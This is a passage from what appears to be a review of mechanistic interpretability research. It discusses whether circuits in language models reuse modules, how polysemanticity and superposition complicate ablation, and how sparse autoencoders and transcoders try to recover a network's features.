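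GPT-2 small does badly on the coloured-objects task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has the indirect-object circuit too. They then used path patching to find the circuit for the new task. Duplicate-token and induction heads connect the "pencil" in the question to the "pencil" in the list, "content gatherer" heads bring the object's identity to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy the colour. When the top 2 per cent of heads are taken for each task, 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit belong to both, which is the 78 per cent overlap that later papers often cite. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head appear only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the coloured-objects circuit.

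The prediction was right about the beginning and end of the mechanism but missed the middle, the content gatherers. Lieberum and colleagues had already described these in another language model, Chinchilla, so by 2023 every class of head in the coloured-objects circuit was in the literature. Someone could have assembled the whole hypothesis from known modules, but Merullo and colleagues found the circuit by patching.

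Merullo and colleagues' next experiment is the best evidence that known modules combine predictably. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not help the mover heads select the right one. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent and the model made no new mistakes.

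This repair has no practical use, because the experimenter has to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, since the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to and redirecting it was bound to help. Redirecting it alone brought accuracy to 78.1 per cent. The inhibition heads are more interesting, because their interaction with the mover heads, worked out on the indirect-object task, correctly predicted the effect of intervening on this one. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

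Merullo and colleagues also made predictions about two less similar tasks. To name a country's capital, the network must recall a fact. Earlier work suggested that early MLPs retrieve the fact and attention heads then copy it out, so the team expected to find the familiar mover heads. Four of the seven mover heads in the capitals circuit were also movers in the other two tasks, although the whole circuit shares only 4 of its 16 components with them. For sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the network must produce a later year, they expected little overlap because MLPs do most of the computation. This circuit shared 3 of its 18 components with the indirect-object circuit and 4 with the coloured-objects circuit. Circuits for unrelated tasks also share some parts, so these low figures make the 78 per cent overlap more impressive.

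### Sequences and string edits

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three tasks that share an obvious abstraction: continuing a series of numerals, of number words and of months. They pruned GPT-2 small one component at a time, keeping a component if the score fell below 80 per cent without it. Four attention heads mattered for all three tasks. Removing any one of them from the circuit reduced performance by 28 to 79 per cent, depending on the head and the task.

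Lan and colleagues labelled the parts with functions only after finding how they connect, and they present the work in that order. One head detects adjacent members of a series; it links "February" to "March" but ignores numerals in a jumbled order. A second head carries this information to the last position, and a third attends to the latest member and promotes the one after it. The third is a "successor head", a type that Gould and colleagues identified independently at about the same time. The MLP in layer 9 seems to produce most of the increment, since the network rarely favours the right answer before that layer.

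Lan and colleagues then ablated the heads of the equivalent circuits in Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta. The model failed on 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33 per cent when they ablated random heads. They infer that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. They may be right, but the full circuits in Llama have 80 to 100 components, and a set that large could include heads the model needs for any prompt about numbers. The experiment can't show which module the tasks share, if any.

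For combining circuits directly, the most explicit test is by Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a transformer of about 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. "Repeat" outputs the string twice, "reverse" outputs it backwards, "echo" doubles the last symbol, "swap" exchanges the first and last, and so on. For each operation they learned a mask over the network's individual activations, where 1 keeps an activation and 0 replaces it with its average. They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping everything that either mask kept:

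$$m_i^{A \cup B} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i^A = 0 \text{ and } m_i^B = 0, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Circuits combined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap + reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap + repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse + echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

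Somebody who knew what each circuit does would not have predicted the results in this table. The first two rows are the successes. Neither "repeat" nor "reverse" can echo alone, but together they mostly can. With hindsight, one can invent an explanation in which the network copies the string, starts again from the wrong end, and then stops. It is much harder to explain why adding "reverse" to "echo" nearly eliminates the ability to echo, or why adding "swap" to "repeat" eliminates the ability to repeat altogether. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the second circuit shifts the network's activations towards its own task, so gaining a new ability may mean losing an old one.

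The successes have another possible explanation. The intact network echoes almost perfectly, and joining two circuits restores more of that network. The combined circuit may therefore echo because it happens to include enough of the parts that echoing uses, rather than because it composes "repeat" with "reverse". Adding the same number of random activations to one of the circuits would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

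The results for "copy" give evidence both for and against a shared copying module. Its circuit is the smallest of the ten and lies largely inside the others, and the circuits for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" can all copy, as one would expect if they shared a module. But the copy circuit cannot repeat a string, even though repeating amounts to copying twice. Something has to start the second pass, and a mask that lists which activations to keep cannot specify that a step should be run again. Darden's diagrams of protein synthesis do specify the order of stages, which is a large part of explaining a composite mechanism.

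### Why modules recur without common descent

Some types of attention head appear in separately trained networks. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they examined that had more than one layer. In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found a sequence-detecting head and a successor head that resemble those in GPT-2 small, a model from a different company with 144 attention heads to Llama's 1,024. The successor head is one of only twelve heads in Llama-2-7B that promote the next member of a series.

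The most likely reason is convergence. Most text repeats names and phrases, so any network that learns to predict text benefits from copying earlier patterns, and two attention heads in sequence are a simple way to do it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal copying task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible settings. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. If real networks behave at all similarly, training can follow only a few routes, which would help explain why separate runs arrive at the same mechanism.

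Convergence supports a weaker expectation than descent does. Where the data and architecture are similar, it gives a reason to expect the same function but not the same details. Wang and colleagues found that the negative movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found a negative mover that attends to the wrong name and lowers its logit, which helps the model answer correctly. It was the most important single head in the circuit. Both types are called negative movers and both lower the logit of the name they attend to, but they have opposite effects on the answer.

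It also matters whether an individual head recurs or only a type of head. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each of two tasks, indirect objects and coloured objects, in two larger versions of GPT-2. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the heads in XL were still movers, but the two tasks used different ones. This is compatible with modular subassembly, because a biologist who proposes that a mechanism contains a reverse transcriptase is proposing a type of enzyme, not a particular molecule. But counting shared heads will understate how far a large network reuses its methods.

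This evidence concerns attention heads, and extending it to neurons or dictionary features would be rash. A head has a limited set of simple behaviours, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current token, and several heads may share the same behaviour.

### Searching with known parts

Researchers have begun to build some functional knowledge into the search for important components. In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) object to the usual practice of finding these components first and interpreting them later. Their method learns the probabilities that each component is unimportant, passes information along, or transforms information. It distinguishes the last two by measuring how much the component changes the similarities between tokens. Ablating the components it selected in GPT-2 cut accuracy on an acronym-completion task by 97.5 per cent, compared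 with 54.7 per cent for the best rival method.

The library has only two roles, and "transforms information" describes too many components to suggest a mechanism. The sorting is debatable even for familiar heads. Zheng and colleagues class name movers as transforming, although Wang and colleagues identified them by the fact that they copy whatever they attend to. The score also measures only what the network loses without the selected components, so, like completeness, it can fail to reveal an omitted part.

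*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to an advance test of reuse. It selects a set of heads using only symbolic prompts, then compares their effect on ordinary-language prompts with that of an equally large set selected on those prompts. The transferred heads had positive effects, which supports partial reuse. However, both tasks end in a yes or no, so the shared heads might handle the answer rather than the reasoning before it. The paper also reviews earlier work, including a study by Nainani and colleagues in which the indirect-object circuit persisted when the prompt changed but gained extra connections from the input. It concludes that investigators should not assume in advance that a mechanism will or won't be reused in a new setting.

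Language models could in principle do the assembling, since their training data includes the literature on circuits, but this also makes their successes hard to interpret, because a model may be reciting a published circuit rather than predicting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 explains the indirect-object circuit. The answer lists name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, and gives the "canonical" head numbers from published work. It attributes that work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. A fair test would need a behaviour whose circuit nobody has published, and a hypothesis written down before the first ablation.

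## What goes wrong when one part does several jobs?

In the published circuits, most attention heads have a single label, such as "induction" or "name mover". The label describes what the head does on the prompts the researchers chose, and the head may do something else on other text. Neurons can be even harder to label. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text. If a library of modules listed this neuron as a citation detector, the entry would be wrong for Korean text.

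### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers tell that a part is polysemantic by observing what it responds to or helps compute. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity to connectionist work of the early 1980s. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that does not mention neurons and has two conditions: each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

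If a layer of two neurons stores one feature on each neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons become polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, so the layer has no superposition. Superposition without polysemantic neurons is impossible, because two directions can overlap only if some neuron responds to both features.

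Polysemantic neurons also appear in layers that have enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied such networks. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features closest to the same neuron, and certain penalties or noise during training kept them there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes another cause, in which training spreads one feature across several neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

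Polysemantic neurons are also easy to overcount. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons that activate most strongly for each class in a dataset. For film reviews, which were classed as good or bad, more than 60 per cent of the selected neurons were the same for both classes. Two random selections of this size would share 30 per cent. Good and bad reviews also use much the same vocabulary, so many of the shared neurons may have a single job that both kinds of review require. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs may contain the same word in different senses. A neuron that activates for river banks and for high-street banks may just be responding to the word "bank".

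### Why a network might share its dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition occurs in very small networks trained on invented data. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, which serve as the features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m < n$, and then rebuild it:

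$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When every feature was active all the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

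Shi and colleagues use a smaller case to explain why sparsity matters. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ works unless both are active, when they cancel and both readings are wrong. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. Storing only feature 1, and always reading feature 2 as zero, gives an error of $p$. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever $p$ is less than one half. If each feature is active one time in twenty, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with only feature 1 stored.

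Elhage and colleagues found that as they varied the sparsity and importance of features, their networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. They considered it very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks.

Their main experiments concerned storage, but a part of a mechanism also has to compute something. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether trained networks compute in superposition. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the training target mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared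 when they removed the mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network without the mixing. Under squared error, it again served half the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, the network served all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To check this, they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, and in every pair tested, the strongest output changed to the second feature. This is good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, although the result depended on an unusual loss.

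The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Liu and colleagues predicted from a toy model that loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width, and measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models, close to the predicted 1. But they looked for superposition only in the final matrix that produces the logits, so the match is little evidence about the layers where most of the computation occurs. Superposition also affects some layers more than others. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features.

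### Three features in two neurons

Superposition can change what an ablation seems to show. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features along the directions

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.866), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

These are 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that also appears in trained toy models. The layer's activity $h$ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. (As in the toy models, a neuron here may be negative.) A later stage reads each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with $h$ and applying ReLU. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature $i$ is

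$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i}(w_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j = f_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} f_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other features to this feature's reading.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Ablation | Neurons 1 and 2 | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | None | −0.5, 0.866 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | None | 0.5, 0.866 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
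| 1, 2 and 3 | None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Neuron 2 set to zero | −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | Neuron 2 set to zero | −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

The later stage recovers a single active feature exactly, because the interference on the other two readings is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are active, it reads each at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none are active.

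A better arrangement would not remove the interference. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \neq j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m},$$

which is 1.5 for three directions in a plane. The triangle has exactly this much, since each of its six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

Suppose an experimenter who does not know the directions ablates neuron 2 by setting it to zero while only feature 2 is active. The reading for feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.25, and the reading for feature 3, which was never in the input, is also 0.25. The two features have the same value on neuron 1 and opposite values on neuron 2, so zeroing neuron 2 erases the difference between them. The experimenter might reasonably report instead that neuron 2 helps to represent feature 2 and suppresses feature 3. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average would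 not help, because that average is also zero if features 2 and 3 are equally common and equally strong.

### Attention heads with several roles

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the joined outputs of the heads in each layer, calculated how much of each direction in its dictionary belonged to each head, and inspected by hand the ten directions most closely associated with each head. They estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on their judgement of which roles are unrelated. It also depends on the dictionary, because a head will appear to have more roles than it does if the autoencoder has divided one role among several directions.

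Successor heads, which promote the next member of a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", are a well-studied example. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould and colleagues report that one such head also predicts acronyms from the words in a text, such as the initials of a long name, and copies earlier tokens. They considered this the cleanest case of polysemantic behaviour yet found in a language model.

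Several heads can also share a single job. He et al. trained replacements for the attention layers in two language models. In the smaller, Pythia-160M, they replaced each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 much simpler ones, each able to write along only one direction, with 64 active at a time. About a quarter of these simpler heads correspond to work that the original model divides among several heads. One of them predicts "you" by induction, a job that two of the original heads in one layer share almost equally.

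*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) shows that tasks share heads when there are too few heads to separate them. A small transformer with four heads used a separate pair for each of two regression tasks. With three heads, every head contributed to both tasks, and one contributed negatively to the first and positively to the second. The case for superposition among heads is weaker in large language models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a theoretical example that compresses three tasks into two heads, but leaves finding real examples to future work.

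Some attention heads with several uses may have only one function. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes "general-purpose" heads in language models that translate. Adjusting where one of these heads attends can improve translation in more than one language direction and for more than one grammatical problem. The paper suggests that the head may supply the same information to several tasks. The apparent variety could also come from testing only a limited set of relations between words.

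### The four conditions

Modular subassembly needs modules that investigators can recognise and that recur, act the same way in new settings and combine predictably. Polysemantic parts can meet some of these conditions, but neurons, heads and MLP layers fail in different ways.

Attention heads are the easiest parts to recognise. A test with repeated random tokens will detect an induction head even if the head does other jobs, but passing the test establishes only that one job. To identify what a neuron does, investigators usually describe what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such texts look coherent for random directions about as often as for trained neurons, so a convincing description is weak evidence that the neuron detects anything in particular. If a feature is spread over six neurons, no single one of them is the module. An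 MLP layer is trivial to find, but a library of modules must classify parts by function, and "the MLP in layer 9" only gives a location.

Individual roles recur across models more than the parts that perform them. Induction and succession appear in separately trained models, but there is no obvious reason why a second model's successor head should also handle acronyms. If Lecomte and colleagues are right that random starting weights can decide which features share a neuron, the combinations should differ between training runs. Even heads with the same role can differ. Kissane and colleagues found that some induction heads act mainly when a long stretch of text has repeated, while others need only a short one. Every transformer has MLP layers, but knowing this does not help anyone choose one for a mechanism.

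The third condition, stable activity, fails most clearly for neurons. In the three-feature example, neuron 1 has the value −0.5 both when feature 2 is active and when feature 3 is, so an investigator cannot tell from that value alone which feature is present. A successor head is easier to handle, because a library entry could list its jobs and the kinds of text in which it does each one. Listing the jobs of an MLP layer would take much longer, because what the layer does depends on which of its thousands of neurons are active, and each neuron may have several jobs.

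Interference makes combinations of features hard to predict, even for an investigator who understands each feature separately. Features 1 and 2 each give the correct reading when active alone, but only half that reading when active together. The error is small if few features are active at once. If at most $k$ features are active, none stronger than 1, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, interference can change a reading by at most $k\mu$. An investigator who knew $k$ and $\mu$ could work out how far to trust a combination, but finding them in a real network requires knowing the features first.

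Heads may interact similarly. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examined heads that put only about 80 per cent of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention often lowered the network's performance when the other heads were active. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the heads act in superposition. But the inhibition and mover heads in GPT-2 Medium combined roughly as Merullo and colleagues expected, so this condition does not fail for every pair of heads. Some of Mondorf and colleagues' string-editing circuits lost abilities when joined, as one would expect if they interfered with each other, but nobody has shown that superposition was the cause.

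### Moonlighting proteins and pleiotropic genes

Biologists use modules even though some biological parts have several jobs. *Why study moonlighting proteins?* (Jeffery, 2015) defines a moonlighting protein as a single protein that performs several biochemical or biophysical functions. For example, cytochrome c helps transfer electrons in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. When damage releases it into the rest of the cell, it starts the process by which the cell kills itself.

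Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is different because those effects may all come from a single function. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* gives the example of phenylketonuria, in which one defective gene can cause both lighter skin and mental disorders. *MoonProt* describes a database of moonlighting proteins that excludes proteins whose many effects all result from one biochemical function.

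The same distinction is useful for neural networks. The general-purpose translation heads resemble pleiotropic genes if they supply one kind of information that many tasks use. So do the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. One library entry can cover such a part if it describes what the part does and leaves the effects to be worked out for each mechanism. A head that both completes acronyms and counts is closer to a moonlighting protein and needs two entries. The number of entries still depends on how finely investigators divide jobs. Geneticists have the same trouble with traits, a term that *The Effect of Developmental Pleiotropy on the Evolution of Insect Immune Genes* describes as ambiguous across biological contexts.

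Biologists can deal with moonlighting proteins partly because a protein is a physical object with a boundary. They can purify it, test each function separately and alter one site on its surface. *Targeting Moonlighting Enzymes in Cancer* treats it as a criterion for moonlighting that disrupting one function, for instance by a mutation, should leave the other intact.

They can also often tell which job the protein is doing from its circumstances. *Moonlighting Proteins* (Cedano, Huerta and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of switch. Cytochrome c's job depends on its location. GAPDH, an enzyme that helps break down sugar, works in groups of four, but under stress the groups separate and single molecules move to the nucleus, where they help regulate genes. Peroxiredoxins normally remove harmful peroxides, but severe oxidation makes them clump together and turns them into chaperones,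 which protect other proteins.

Moonlighting still causes problems. Cedano and colleagues note that researchers usually discover second functions by luck, and that these functions complicate knock-out experiments, the biologist's version of ablation. Related proteins also often don't share second functions. Jeffery describes two forms of the enzyme aconitase in mammalian cells that carry out the same step in the citric acid cycle. The form in the cytoplasm also binds messenger RNA and helps the cell respond to changes in iron, while the mitochondrial form helps maintain mitochondrial DNA. A biologist could safely reuse "aconitase" as a module for the shared reaction but not for either second job.

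Some of the same methods help with attention heads. A head has its own matrices, so an experimenter can disable, or ablate, it without altering its neighbours. Which of its jobs it does depends on the prompt, as GAPDH's job depends on the cell's condition. The head also operates separately at each token position, so researchers can ablate it at one position and leave it working at the others, a little like studying a protein in one compartment of the cell. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) warns that ablating a head with several functions can disrupt all of them at once, so the result may show that the head matters but not what it does. Restricting the ablation to particular prompts and positions reduces this problem, provided the head does its jobs on different prompts or at different positions.

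A neuron's jobs are harder to separate than a protein's. A cell contains many copies of a protein, so some can do one job while others do another. But a neuron has only one value at a given token position, and every active feature may contribute to it. Context can separate those features only when few of them are active together. Although neurons have clear boundaries, a feature in superposition is spread across several of them, so isolating one neuron does not isolate the feature.

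An experimenter who knew the directions could try to remove a feature instead of a neuron. In the three-feature example, deleting the component of $h$ along $w_2$ removes feature 2 completely. But when feature 1 is the only active feature, the deletion also lowers its reading from 1 to 0.75, because the two directions overlap. The functions are therefore not independent by the standard for moonlighting enzymes. Subtracting $w_2$ multiplied by the ReLU reading for feature 2 is safer, because it leaves feature 1 untouched when it is active alone. To do this in a trained network, researchers first have to find the directions, using dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders.

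## Do sparse-autoencoder features supply a usable list of parts?

In the three-feature example, an experimenter who knew the three directions could read the features off two polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates such directions by learning to reproduce each of a layer's activations from a few entries in its dictionary.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

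$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into one number for each dictionary entry, or latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

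$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. $S$ is often the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that only the $k$ largest activations survive. With an L1 penalty, researchers fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions.

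Researchers hoped that a large enough SAE dictionary would list the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its entries do not divide into smaller ones. A canonical dictionary would be a component basis that did not depend on the investigator's choices. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream, with about 40 latents active at a time.

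*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions, because one direction reconstructs the pair as well as two would.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but a mechanism also needs activities. Suppose researchers want to know how a latent before an MLP affects a latent after it. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it depends on everything else in the prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider MLP in which few units are active at once. The loss, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives it, is

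$$L = \lVert \hat{x} - \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $z$ holds the latents' activations. The only change from an SAE is the target, which is now the MLP's output instead of its input.

Connections between latents then become simple. If latent $s$ in one layer has activation $a_s$ and writes along direction $d_s$, and latent $t$ in a later layer reads along direction $e_t$, the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ at the same token position is

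$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

Only $a_s$ depends on the prompt. The product $d_s \cdot e_t$ is fixed, like the virtual weights between stages of a transformer, so a library of modules can list it as a property of the pair.

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. A latent in layer $\ell'$ reads the stream there but can write to the output of every MLP from that layer on. The reconstruction of the MLP output in layer $\ell$ is therefore

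$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

A feature that persists through ten layers can then appear once in a circuit instead of ten times. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was very confident or wrong.

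To study a single prompt, the method adds back whatever the transcoder missed. The difference $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ becomes an error node in the graph, which makes the outputs match the original model's exactly. However, error nodes have no incoming edges, so a graph can show what an error contributes to but not what produced it. In Darden's terms, an error node is a black box. The method also holds attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. It can therefore trace the information a head moves but can't explain why the head attended where it did, which is most of the explanation for an induction head.

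The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes include the active latents and whose edges are their direct contributions to one another. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group latents with similar roles by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the published diagram has boxes of one or more latents for the words in the name, for saying each word's first letter, and for saying "DAG".

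The dictionary supplies a first set of parts, and grouping them is a second choice about what counts as a part. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes this grouping as slow manual work and uses a language model to do it instead. The paper reports that the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts that require such a step before naming a capital. This is encouraging for steps that researchers already expect. But *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* points out that the labels on individual latents often come from the texts that activate them, and that nobody has checked the labels by intervention.

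### Larger dictionaries add entries and combine old ones

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can move a latent from one SAE to another and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduces the smaller one's error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

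Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2 small, latents whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. They called these novel latents and the rest reconstruction latents. Reconstruction latents could replace similar entries in the smaller dictionary but not be added alongside them.

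Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10 per cent, closing roughly half the gap in error between the two SAEs, so the smaller one was incomplete. Error still fell slightly between the SAEs with 49,152 and 98,304 latents, from 1.21 to 1.14, so there is no sign of a size at which the list is complete.

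The reconstruction latents cause a different problem. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as though the larger one had merged them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for every combination, such as "blue square". Each coloured shape then activates one latent instead of two, but "blue" and "square" no longer have their own latents.

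Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

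The decompositions explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may include something particular to Einstein that no combination of general topics supplies. GPT-4o-mini also read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This test was a little too easy, because the same model had written each meta-latent's description from the latents that use it, possibly including the right answer. Better evidence is that the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with those of the ordinary SAE, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many entries in the large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of entries in a small one.

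### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE may also replace one latent from a smaller SAE with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a small l. They consider such splits fairly harmless because an investigator can find both latents and recombine them.

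Feature absorption is harder to notice. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S. It activates on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. Chanin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter from the model's activations. The probe classified "short" correctly, so the activations contained the information that latent 6510 missed.

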